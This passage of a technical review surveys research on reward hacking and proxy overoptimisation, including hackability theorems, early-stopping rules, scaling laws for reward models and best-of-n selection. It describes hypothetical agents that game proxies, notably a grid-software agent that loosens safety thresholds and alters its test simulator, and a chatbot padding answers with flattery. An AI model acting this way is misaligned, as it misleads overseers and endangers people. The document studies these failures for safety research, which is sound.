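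Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with true utility almost everywhere. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches with four possible settings. Its values match those of the people in charge for three settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states form a continuous range, no test on random states can exclude every such proxy unless it demands perfect agreement. One can always construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to true utility at the worst state. A strong enough optimiser will find the spike even though a random test will probably miss it.

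### Protecting features, changing the proxy and stopping

The simplest remedy is to forbid the optimiser from changing the unseen features. If the designer also sets the proxy equal to true utility with those features fixed at their current values, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In Neth's example, the optimiser would stop when the budget ran out, at 6.58 from the first start and 6.00 from the second. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, the optimiser would have to avoid affecting many features that nobody has listed.

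They also consider a designer who can replace the proxy or switch the optimiser off at regular intervals. If the optimiser may do anything that raises the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it might destroy much of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. They therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, reducing omitted features only when this is needed to increase included ones. At each interval, the designer works out how much true utility would rise if each feature received slightly more resources, and builds the proxy from the features where it would rise most. True utility then rises for a while, after which the designer must choose again.

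In Neth's example, when x is 4 and y is 2, a little extra spending buys four times as much y as x, so the designer should switch the proxy from x to y. True utility then rises from 6 towards 6.64 as the two features become equal. If nobody intervenes at that point, the optimiser continues until y is 4.25 and x is 0. The designer therefore has to revise the proxy often relative to how fast the optimiser changes the world.

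Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. The designer repeatedly builds a proxy from the features where extra resources would add the most and the least utility, and the optimiser holds all other features fixed. The proof assumes compactness and diminishing returns.

Neth objects that different features enter the proxy at different times, so the designer must be able to measure all of them and know how much each currently adds to true utility. A designer who knew all this would have little need for a proxy. The objection is strongest for features that nobody can measure, and weaker when the features can be measured but measuring them all at once is too expensive. For example, a ministry could test maths one year and inspect music teaching the next, although it would still have to judge which needed more attention.

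Stopping optimisation when true utility starts to fall requires less knowledge, since people only need to tell whether it is rising or falling. Neth thinks this could work for public policy and for AI systems that let people switch them off. It can come with guarantees if the designer knows an upper bound on how far the proxy departs from the goal. In the two-feature example, stopping when true utility peaks does as well as protecting y.

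It may be hard to know the direction, however, when true utility depends on things nobody measures. The harm may also take time to show. In the table, true utility falls from 6.00 to 4.90 while x rises only from 4.0 to 4.2, so even a short delay can cause a large loss. An unrelated natural disaster could also make a good policy look harmful, and good luck elsewhere could hide the damage from a bad one.

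### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the goal a proxy would need for a very capable AI system to maximise the proxy safely. In their model, the environment determines which outcomes each policy can produce, and a true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward in advance. The AI system then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

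They compare this system with two baselines. The first is an *uninformed policy*, chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal. For example, a robot that runs on an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The best expected true reward from such a policy is V₀, which they interpret as the value of the world before the AI system is deployed.

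The second baseline is an *uninformed reward*. The robot understands the world perfectly but maximises something unrelated to what people want, such as the output of a random network that scores its camera images. A sufficiently capable robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest. The best expected true reward in this case is V̄, and Marklund and colleagues have in mind situations where V̄ is close to zero and far below V₀. They support this gap with informal examples like the robot, but do not derive it.

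A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold V†. The threshold can lie anywhere from V₀ down to V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the best uninformed reward. If the threshold is V₀, a result slightly worse than having no AI system counts as a catastrophe. The term has its ordinary meaning only if the threshold is so far below V₀ that falling short of it would be a disaster.

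To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ).

The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, the first landing heads with probability V† and the second with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. In each possible environment, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over the environments gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

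A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely environments, each with a different set of possible outcomes, of which one in 1,000 is good. The designer writes the proxy before knowing which environment is real. For an even chance of a good outcome, the proxy must give its highest score to a good outcome in about half of the environments. Raising the chance from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 4 bits of information per environment. The designer can't use what is good in one environment to infer what is good in another, so the total is about 4,000 bits.

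### How large the requirement is

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement would be prohibitive for a realistic AI system. They consider an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

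This estimate of the first factor seems too high. The formula depends on the information needed to pick out any safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough to identify a safe one. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. In the simple case above, with one safe outcome in a trillion and a billion environments, the bound is about 19 billion bits, or 2.4 gigabytes. That is a lot to collect from human comparisons of two answers, which give at most one bit each. But developers already train language models on much more text than that, and some of it concerns what people value. The true requirement could be much larger, since the formula gives only a minimum.

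The number of outcomes to cover is also uncertain. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another, even if they differ only by a single line in a log. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which similar outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The result then depends on how often a group is attainable. They argue that a group need not be attainable more often than a single outcome, if its members are always attainable together.

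The requirement is much smaller if the members are attainable independently. Suppose each group has a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the factor 1/p is a million, but if their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time and 1/p is only 1.6. Real environments probably lie between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work.

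### Why competence is the danger

In this model, harm comes from the ability to reach unusual outcomes. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The outage count improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent could hardly get a software change accepted, let alone do this. The designer can forbid each trick after discovering it, but cannot list all the tricks in advance.

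Limited optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a mixture of the best uninformed policies. The optimisation pressure λ corresponds to 1/β in the objective for training language models. They prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better expected result than V₀. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies in the mixture sometimes turn out better than others. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law".

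As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the policies in the starting mixture. If policies with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher true reward, a little optimisation helps. Stronger optimisation favours policies that are very rare in the mixture, and the covariance provides little information about their true reward.

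The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and its proof uses one that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Optimising other proxies can reduce the true reward from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example with five possible outputs. The true reward rose to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40 under strong optimisation when the proxy overrated outputs that were rare at first, but it fell immediately when the largest error was on an output that was already common. A designer should therefore check the proxy against the goal on ordinary outputs from the base policy before relying on weak optimisation.

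### Fixed objectives, outcomes and exact maximisation

The designer in this model has to specify so much because the proxy must be ready before anyone knows the environment. In the case with 1,000 environments, a designer who could wait to learn which one was real would need to provide only about 4 bits instead of 4,000. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems should keep learning what people want, for instance by asking them about outcomes the systems are unsure of. They have not shown when this would be enough, which would depend on whether people can judge the outcomes and whether the system influences their answers.

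The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on outcomes. A designer could avoid it by scoring actions directly, for example by training the system to imitate people, but this gives up much of the benefit of a very capable system. A reward for curing cancer can lead to a cure that nobody knows how to find, whereas imitation mostly produces what people already know how to do. The distinction between outcomes and actions is also not always sharp. In the software example, the outcome includes logs, so a reward for outcomes could penalise a logged action such as editing the simulator.

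Finally, the agent knows the environment completely and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem likewise requires the proxy to reach its maximum, and in Neth's example an optimiser that stopped at 94% of the maximum would have done no net harm. Developers of real AI systems usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model does not explicitly maximise its training objective while in use, though it might behave as if it were maximising some objective. They leave open when such systems are safe.

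## When raising one score can lower another

A proxy can rank every action correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher score. This can happen when policies mix several actions and the proxy exaggerates how much better one action is than another.

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with true rewards (the goal, G) of 0, 1 and 2. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, which differ only by an extra point for the best action. A policy that always takes the middle action earns 1 on both measures. A policy that takes the worst action 60% of the time and the best action 40% of the time earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in proxy reward, but only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

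The same thing can happen in a school league table. If pupils with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 1 and 3 marks, the exam ranks every pair of pupils correctly. But a school where 60% of pupils have ability 0 and 40% have ability 2 gets a higher average mark than a school where every pupil has ability 1 (1.2 against 1), even though its average ability is lower (0.8 against 1).

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if such a switch exists. Formally, the pair is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

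J_M(π′) > J_M(π) and J_G(π′) < J_G(π),

where J_M and J_G are the expected total proxy reward and true reward. The definition does not ask whether any optimiser would make the switch. Skalse and colleagues chose it partly because training is unpredictable, and they did not want to assume which policies an agent will pass through.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In the example, a policy that chooses randomly between the worst and best actions has the same true reward as the middle action if it picks the best action with probability 1/2, and the same proxy reward if that probability is 1/3. At any probability between 1/3 and 1/2, the policy therefore has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the middle action.

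Skalse and colleagues generalise this argument. They consider one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. (If no such policies exist and neither reward is constant, the pair is hackable.) Any third policy has the same true reward as choosing the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise. Its proxy reward also matches such a random choice, possibly with a different probability. If the two probabilities differ, a random choice with a probability between them allows a harmful switch to or from the third policy. If they are equal for every policy, the two rewards order all policies identically.

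This proof requires an agent that can toss a coin once at the start and stick to the result. Many agents instead choose a new action at every step, using only the current state. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" reaches one end, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth.

For these agents the proof uses visit counts, F(s, a), which measure how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is

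J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. This formula is linear in the visit counts, whatever the reward R. In the three-action example, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of the actions, so the possible policies fill a triangle with one action at each corner. Policies with equal true reward lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run at different angles, then from any point inside the triangle some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If they run at the same angle, the two rewards order the policies either identically or in reverse, and reversed rewards are hackable.

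So over all policies that may act randomly, a pair is safe only if the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them is constant. The result holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. It also holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets still contains a policy that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

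### Fixed lists of policies

The result changes if the agent is not allowed to act randomly. In the three-action example, only the corners of the triangle remain, and the proxy ranks those correctly.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because the kitchen's reward can cancel a one-room difference in the proxy but not reverse it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns a higher true reward. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that remains.

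Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot is allowed to act randomly. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, on half the days, averages 0.5 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

A *simplification* is a proxy that treats some policies as equal when the true reward distinguishes them, but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. In the three-action example without randomness, proxy rewards of 0, 0 and 1 would be a simplification. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is not one, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when they are equally valuable. Designers cannot always choose which policies to treat as equal. In an environment with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that, for each possible ordering, only one particular pair could be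 made equal without making all four equal.

They also prove that any finite set of policies has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore not enough, because a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them is unsafe, and one that scores them equally is constant.

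### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Hackability concerns pairs of policies, whereas Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path an optimiser takes through the space of policies. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners are deterministic policies. The triangle above is a simple case. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this shape, and Karwowski and colleagues measure how far two rewards differ by the angle between their directions, ignoring any part of a reward that no change of policy can affect. An angle of 0° means the rewards order all policies identically.

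If the angle is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But the path eventually reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose a chatbot can give a wrong answer, a correct answer padded with flattery, or a plain correct answer. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model overrates flattery and scores them 0, 3 and 2. The angle between the two rewards is 49°. The table shows the path along which the proxy rises fastest, starting with all three answers equally likely.

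| Stage | Wrong | Padded | Plain | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| No wrong answers left | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the chatbot raises both the proxy and the true reward by giving fewer wrong answers. Once it gives no wrong answers, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing plain answers with padded ones, so the true reward falls back to its starting value.

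The true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to that face. For the chatbot these angles are 49° and 19°, which meets this condition. With the earlier proxy of 0, 1 and 3, they are 11° and 41°, so the true reward keeps rising along the same kind of path until the agent always takes the best action. The proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks with each turn, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation continues.

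### Early stopping with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues turn this geometry into a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Before each step, the designer compares the step's gain in proxy reward with the distance it moves the visit counts, and stops if

gain / distance < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance).

(The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

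To see why this works, suppose the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be a further θ away, which puts it φ + θ from the step. If that sum exceeds 90°, the step lowers some true reward that the designer cannot rule out. The inequality expresses this condition. For the chatbot, replacing plain answers with padded ones is at 71° to the proxy, and θ is 49°. The sum is 120°, so the rule stops training when the wrong answers run out, at a true reward of 1.40.

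If the true reward function is within θ of the proxy, the true reward never falls before the rule stops training. If the gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking, as it does when the optimiser always takes the steepest route, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path. The worst case covers every true reward function of a given size within θ of the proxy.

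To get this guarantee, the designer must sometimes stop too soon. With the proxy of 0, 1 and 3, the steepest path from equal probabilities meets a face when the agent takes the best action 75% of the time and the middle action 25% of the time, which gives a true reward of 1.75. A designer who knew that the angle was 11° would continue to a true reward of 2, but one who knew only that it was below 45° would have to stop at 1.75.

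A bound that is too low removes the protection. If the chatbot's designer believed the angle was at most 15°, the sum would be 86° and training would continue until every answer was padded. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement. The visit counts are also hard to compute in large environments, but a designer can approximate them by running the policy many times.

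In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues suggest refining the proxy whenever the rule would stop training, then continuing with the better proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the refinements eventually make the proxy accurate enough. A designer could then save expensive human judgements for the points where the proxy could be misleading.

### How often the true reward fell

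Karwowski and colleagues looked for falls in the true reward as an agent optimised a proxy harder. They used small simulated environments, including grids, trees, a walk along a cliff edge and randomly generated worlds. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and used ten blends of the two as proxies. The agent received a bonus for acting randomly, and reducing the bonus increased the optimisation pressure. A second way of varying the pressure gave similar results. The true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

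That figure depends heavily on how they generated the proxies. People do not design proxies by blending in random rewards, and an agent in a richer environment may find ways to raise the proxy that don't exist in a small grid. The falls were also mostly small. In a separate set of random environments, the fitted average fall, counting cases with none as zero, was 0.3% of the gap between the worst and best policies when the agent counted only the next step's reward, and 1.0% when it gave future rewards nearly full weight. Falls were larger when the angle between the rewards was wider, while the number of states had no clear effect.

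The early-stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the randomly generated worlds, the average loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss. On the cliff edge, the median loss was over 40%. Stopping early sometimes increased the true reward, by as much as 62%. The falls averaged around 1%, so losing 10% or more to prevent them is worthwhile only where even a rare fall would be very serious. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for such cases.

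### Is hackability too strict a test?

Under the strict definition, a proxy with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.001 is hackable when the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so learning that a particular one is hackable reveals little about it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that hackability does not show whether the policy an agent ends up with does good or harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement that a proxy be unhackable "clearly too restrictive" and instead define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy.

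The objection is right about individual proxies. With the proxy of 0, 1 and 3, best-of-n sampling never lowers the expected true reward, because the draw with the highest proxy reward also has the highest true reward. Ideal training with a KL penalty never lowers it either, because a proxy that ranks the actions correctly cannot have a negative covariance with the true reward under any policy. Neither method would switch from the middle action to the 60/40 mix.

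A proxy that ranks single actions correctly can still misrank whole plans. Suppose an agent must either take the middle action five times or take the best action twice and the worst three times. The first plan earns 5 in both proxy and true reward. The second earns 6 in proxy reward but 4 in true reward, so an agent that maximises the proxy chooses the worse plan, even without acting randomly.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. The definition also covers policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, they consider it unlikely that an agent learning to wash dishes would also solve climate change. They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

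The size of the reversals does separate good proxies from bad ones. With the proxy of 0, 1 and 3, a switch that does not lower the proxy can lower the true reward, which runs from 0 to 2, by at most 1/3. With the reward model that favours flattery, the maximum loss is 4/3. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops this idea for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent looks about ten steps ahead and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001, no switch between policies can raise the total reward by more than 0.1 in the model while lowering it by more than 0.1 in reality. The total reward can be as high as 10, so a reversal within this limit would rarely matter.

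The strict theorem is still useful. It shows that nobody can guarantee that every increase in a simplified reward for a narrow task will also serve people's wider values, unless the reward already orders policies as those values do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety requires limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or using methods that do not optimise a reward. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

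Comparing two policies may be enough for that check. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that maximises a repaired proxy, and proves that the pair of rewards is not hackable relative to that set. The proxy may still misrank many other policies, but this does no harm if the designer only deploys one of those two.

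## What happens to the goal as optimisation increases

Under the theories described so far, the goal can keep rising, level off or fall as someone optimises a proxy. To find out which happens with a language model, researchers have to measure the goal at many levels of optimisation, and asking people to judge that many answers is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. Many later experiments use the same design.

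### A large reward model in place of people

The large model, called the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters. The base policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the gold model picked the better answer in each. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these choices to train smaller reward models as proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning (which adjusts the policy by trial and error), and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

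The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the gold score of the base policy to 0. The fitted curves for the gold score are

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how much the goal gains from optimisation and β measures how fast the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the formula gives these scores:

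| n | 1 | 10 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The fall is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example the gold score would not return to 0 until n reached about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the match at higher n was a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

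### Larger proxies, more data and KL penalties

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning, α barely changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, whereas going through the same data four times did not change it.

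Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a better score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies.

More surprisingly, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. Runs with different penalties followed the same gold-score curve and stopped at different points along it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. There are also theoretical reasons to expect other limits, such as one on chi-squared divergence, to behave differently.

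Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, so the divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. At equal proxy scores, the two methods gave much more similar results, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

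Independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

A natural remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If α and β stay constant, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that splitting a run into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to three would add 1.10 × β × d, and going from three to six only 0.69 × β × d more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

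### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods do not use a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

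The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well too. When the penalty for moving away from the base policy was weak, models often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the comparisons leave the policy free to favour answers that nobody has compared. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. A policy that gives each answer half the time fits these data as well as any policy can. But a policy that almost always gives a third answer, C, fits them equally well as long as A and B remain equally likely, even if C is a terrible answer.

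### Four shapes under best-of-n

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed which shapes can occur when a system selects among sampled answers. Rank the base policy's answers by proxy score, and let u be the share of answers that a given answer outscores. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of

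∫ r(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n × u^(n − 1) moves towards the top ranks, so the result increasingly depends on how good the answers with the highest proxy scores are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average accuracy. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases by the slope of r(u) at the two ends:

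| Slope of r(u) at the lowest ranks | Slope of r(u) at the highest ranks | True reward as n increases |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Keeps rising |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Down | Down | Keeps falling |

As an example of the second case, suppose r(u) rises linearly from 0 at the lowest rank to 1 at the 90th percentile, then falls linearly to 0 at the top. One random answer has an expected true reward of 0.50. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.69, the maximum. Best-of-10 gives 0.59, best-of-15 gives slightly less than a random answer, and best-of-100 gives 0.10. Although the proxy ranks the bottom 90% of answers correctly, it is safe only for very light selection.

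However, the slopes at the ends are not always enough to predict how optimisation affects the goal. If the peak of r(u) in this example were below the median instead of at the 90th percentile, best-of-2 would already be worse than a random answer, even though r(u) still slopes up at the lowest ranks.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n, the number of draws, increases, which is too strong. Suppose answers are good (worth 1) if their proxy scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad (worth 0) otherwise. The chance of a good answer is 40% with one draw, 61% with best-of-3, 5% with best-of-50 and 63% with best-of-1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof shows that a quantity changes sign only once as the rank u varies, but the conclusion follows only if this also holds as n varies.

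*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves the result under the safer condition that r(u) itself has a single peak. Under this condition, once an extra sample stops helping, no later sample helps either. The condition can fail when results are averaged over many prompts. If easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late, the average may have several turning points, and a developer should look at the two groups separately.

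For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple condition for a rise and then a fall. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, it happens when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

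n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives an n of about 7. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5, n is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore greatly change how much selection looks safe.

### Finding the stopping point

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best n from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves

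∫ r(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n − 1) du = 0.

The left side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with n. Increasing n slightly makes answers above rank e^(−1/n) more likely to win and answers below it less likely. When n is 4, this rank is the 78th percentile. HedgeTune searches for the n at which the true reward gained above this rank equals the true reward lost below it.

The same method works for soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. A single setting controls how strongly it favours them. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top 5% of scores, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

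They also trained small reward models on a gold model's choices, sometimes after corrupting 25% of the labels. Tuning found the peak when the gold score rose and then fell, but if a proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was not to use it.

HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true rewards for the sample, although only once. With those rewards, one can also estimate the expected true reward at every n and choose the n with the highest estimate, which still works if there are several turning points. Both methods need enough answers from the top ranks, which a small random sample mostly misses.

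### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer with more comparisons can usually train a better proxy and optimise it harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much the extra data can help. With C as the number of comparisons, the average gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pC) } ).

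Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible answers, and K is the maximum KL divergence from the base policy. In the model, all prompts share one large pool of answers, and p is the probability that an answer from the pool suits a given prompt. A higher p makes comparisons collected for some prompts more useful for others. Rewards are independent across answers and normally distributed.

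The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which uses only the divergence. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its expected reward is the average. A standard inequality relating KL divergence to averages shows that a policy whose KL divergence from the base is at most K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, giving σ√(2K).

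The other step depends only on the data. C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, of which about 2pC suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so on average the policy can do no better than picking the best of those 2pC. The expected maximum of that many normal rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pC)). Both limits apply, so the policy's expected gain over the average is at most the smaller of the two.

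With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, about 600 of the compared answers suit each prompt and the data limit is 3.58σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit to only 3.77σ, and reaching twice the original limit would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

The practical rule is to set K near log(pC). A smaller K gives up possible gains, while a larger one does not raise the bound but gives the optimiser more room to exploit the proxy's errors. The bound alone does not imply that the goal will fall, because it is only an upper limit and stays flat once K is large enough.

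Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the rule is more useful for adjusting K than for choosing its initial value. Ten times as much data justifies raising K by at most about 2.3. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, that allows at most a tenfold increase in n. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that comes close to the limit by comparing every pair within a smaller group of answers. For that dataset, the useful n grows only with the square root of C, so ten times the data would justify raising n only about threefold. A developer who gets more data should therefore raise n in steps and check the goal after each one.

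### Testing the limit

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold score, then checked how that peak depended on C.

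A curve of the form a + b√(log C) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks for the smallest proxy, while a curve based on √C explained 80% and one based on C explained 57%. Across all three proxies, the √(log C) curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of the labels.

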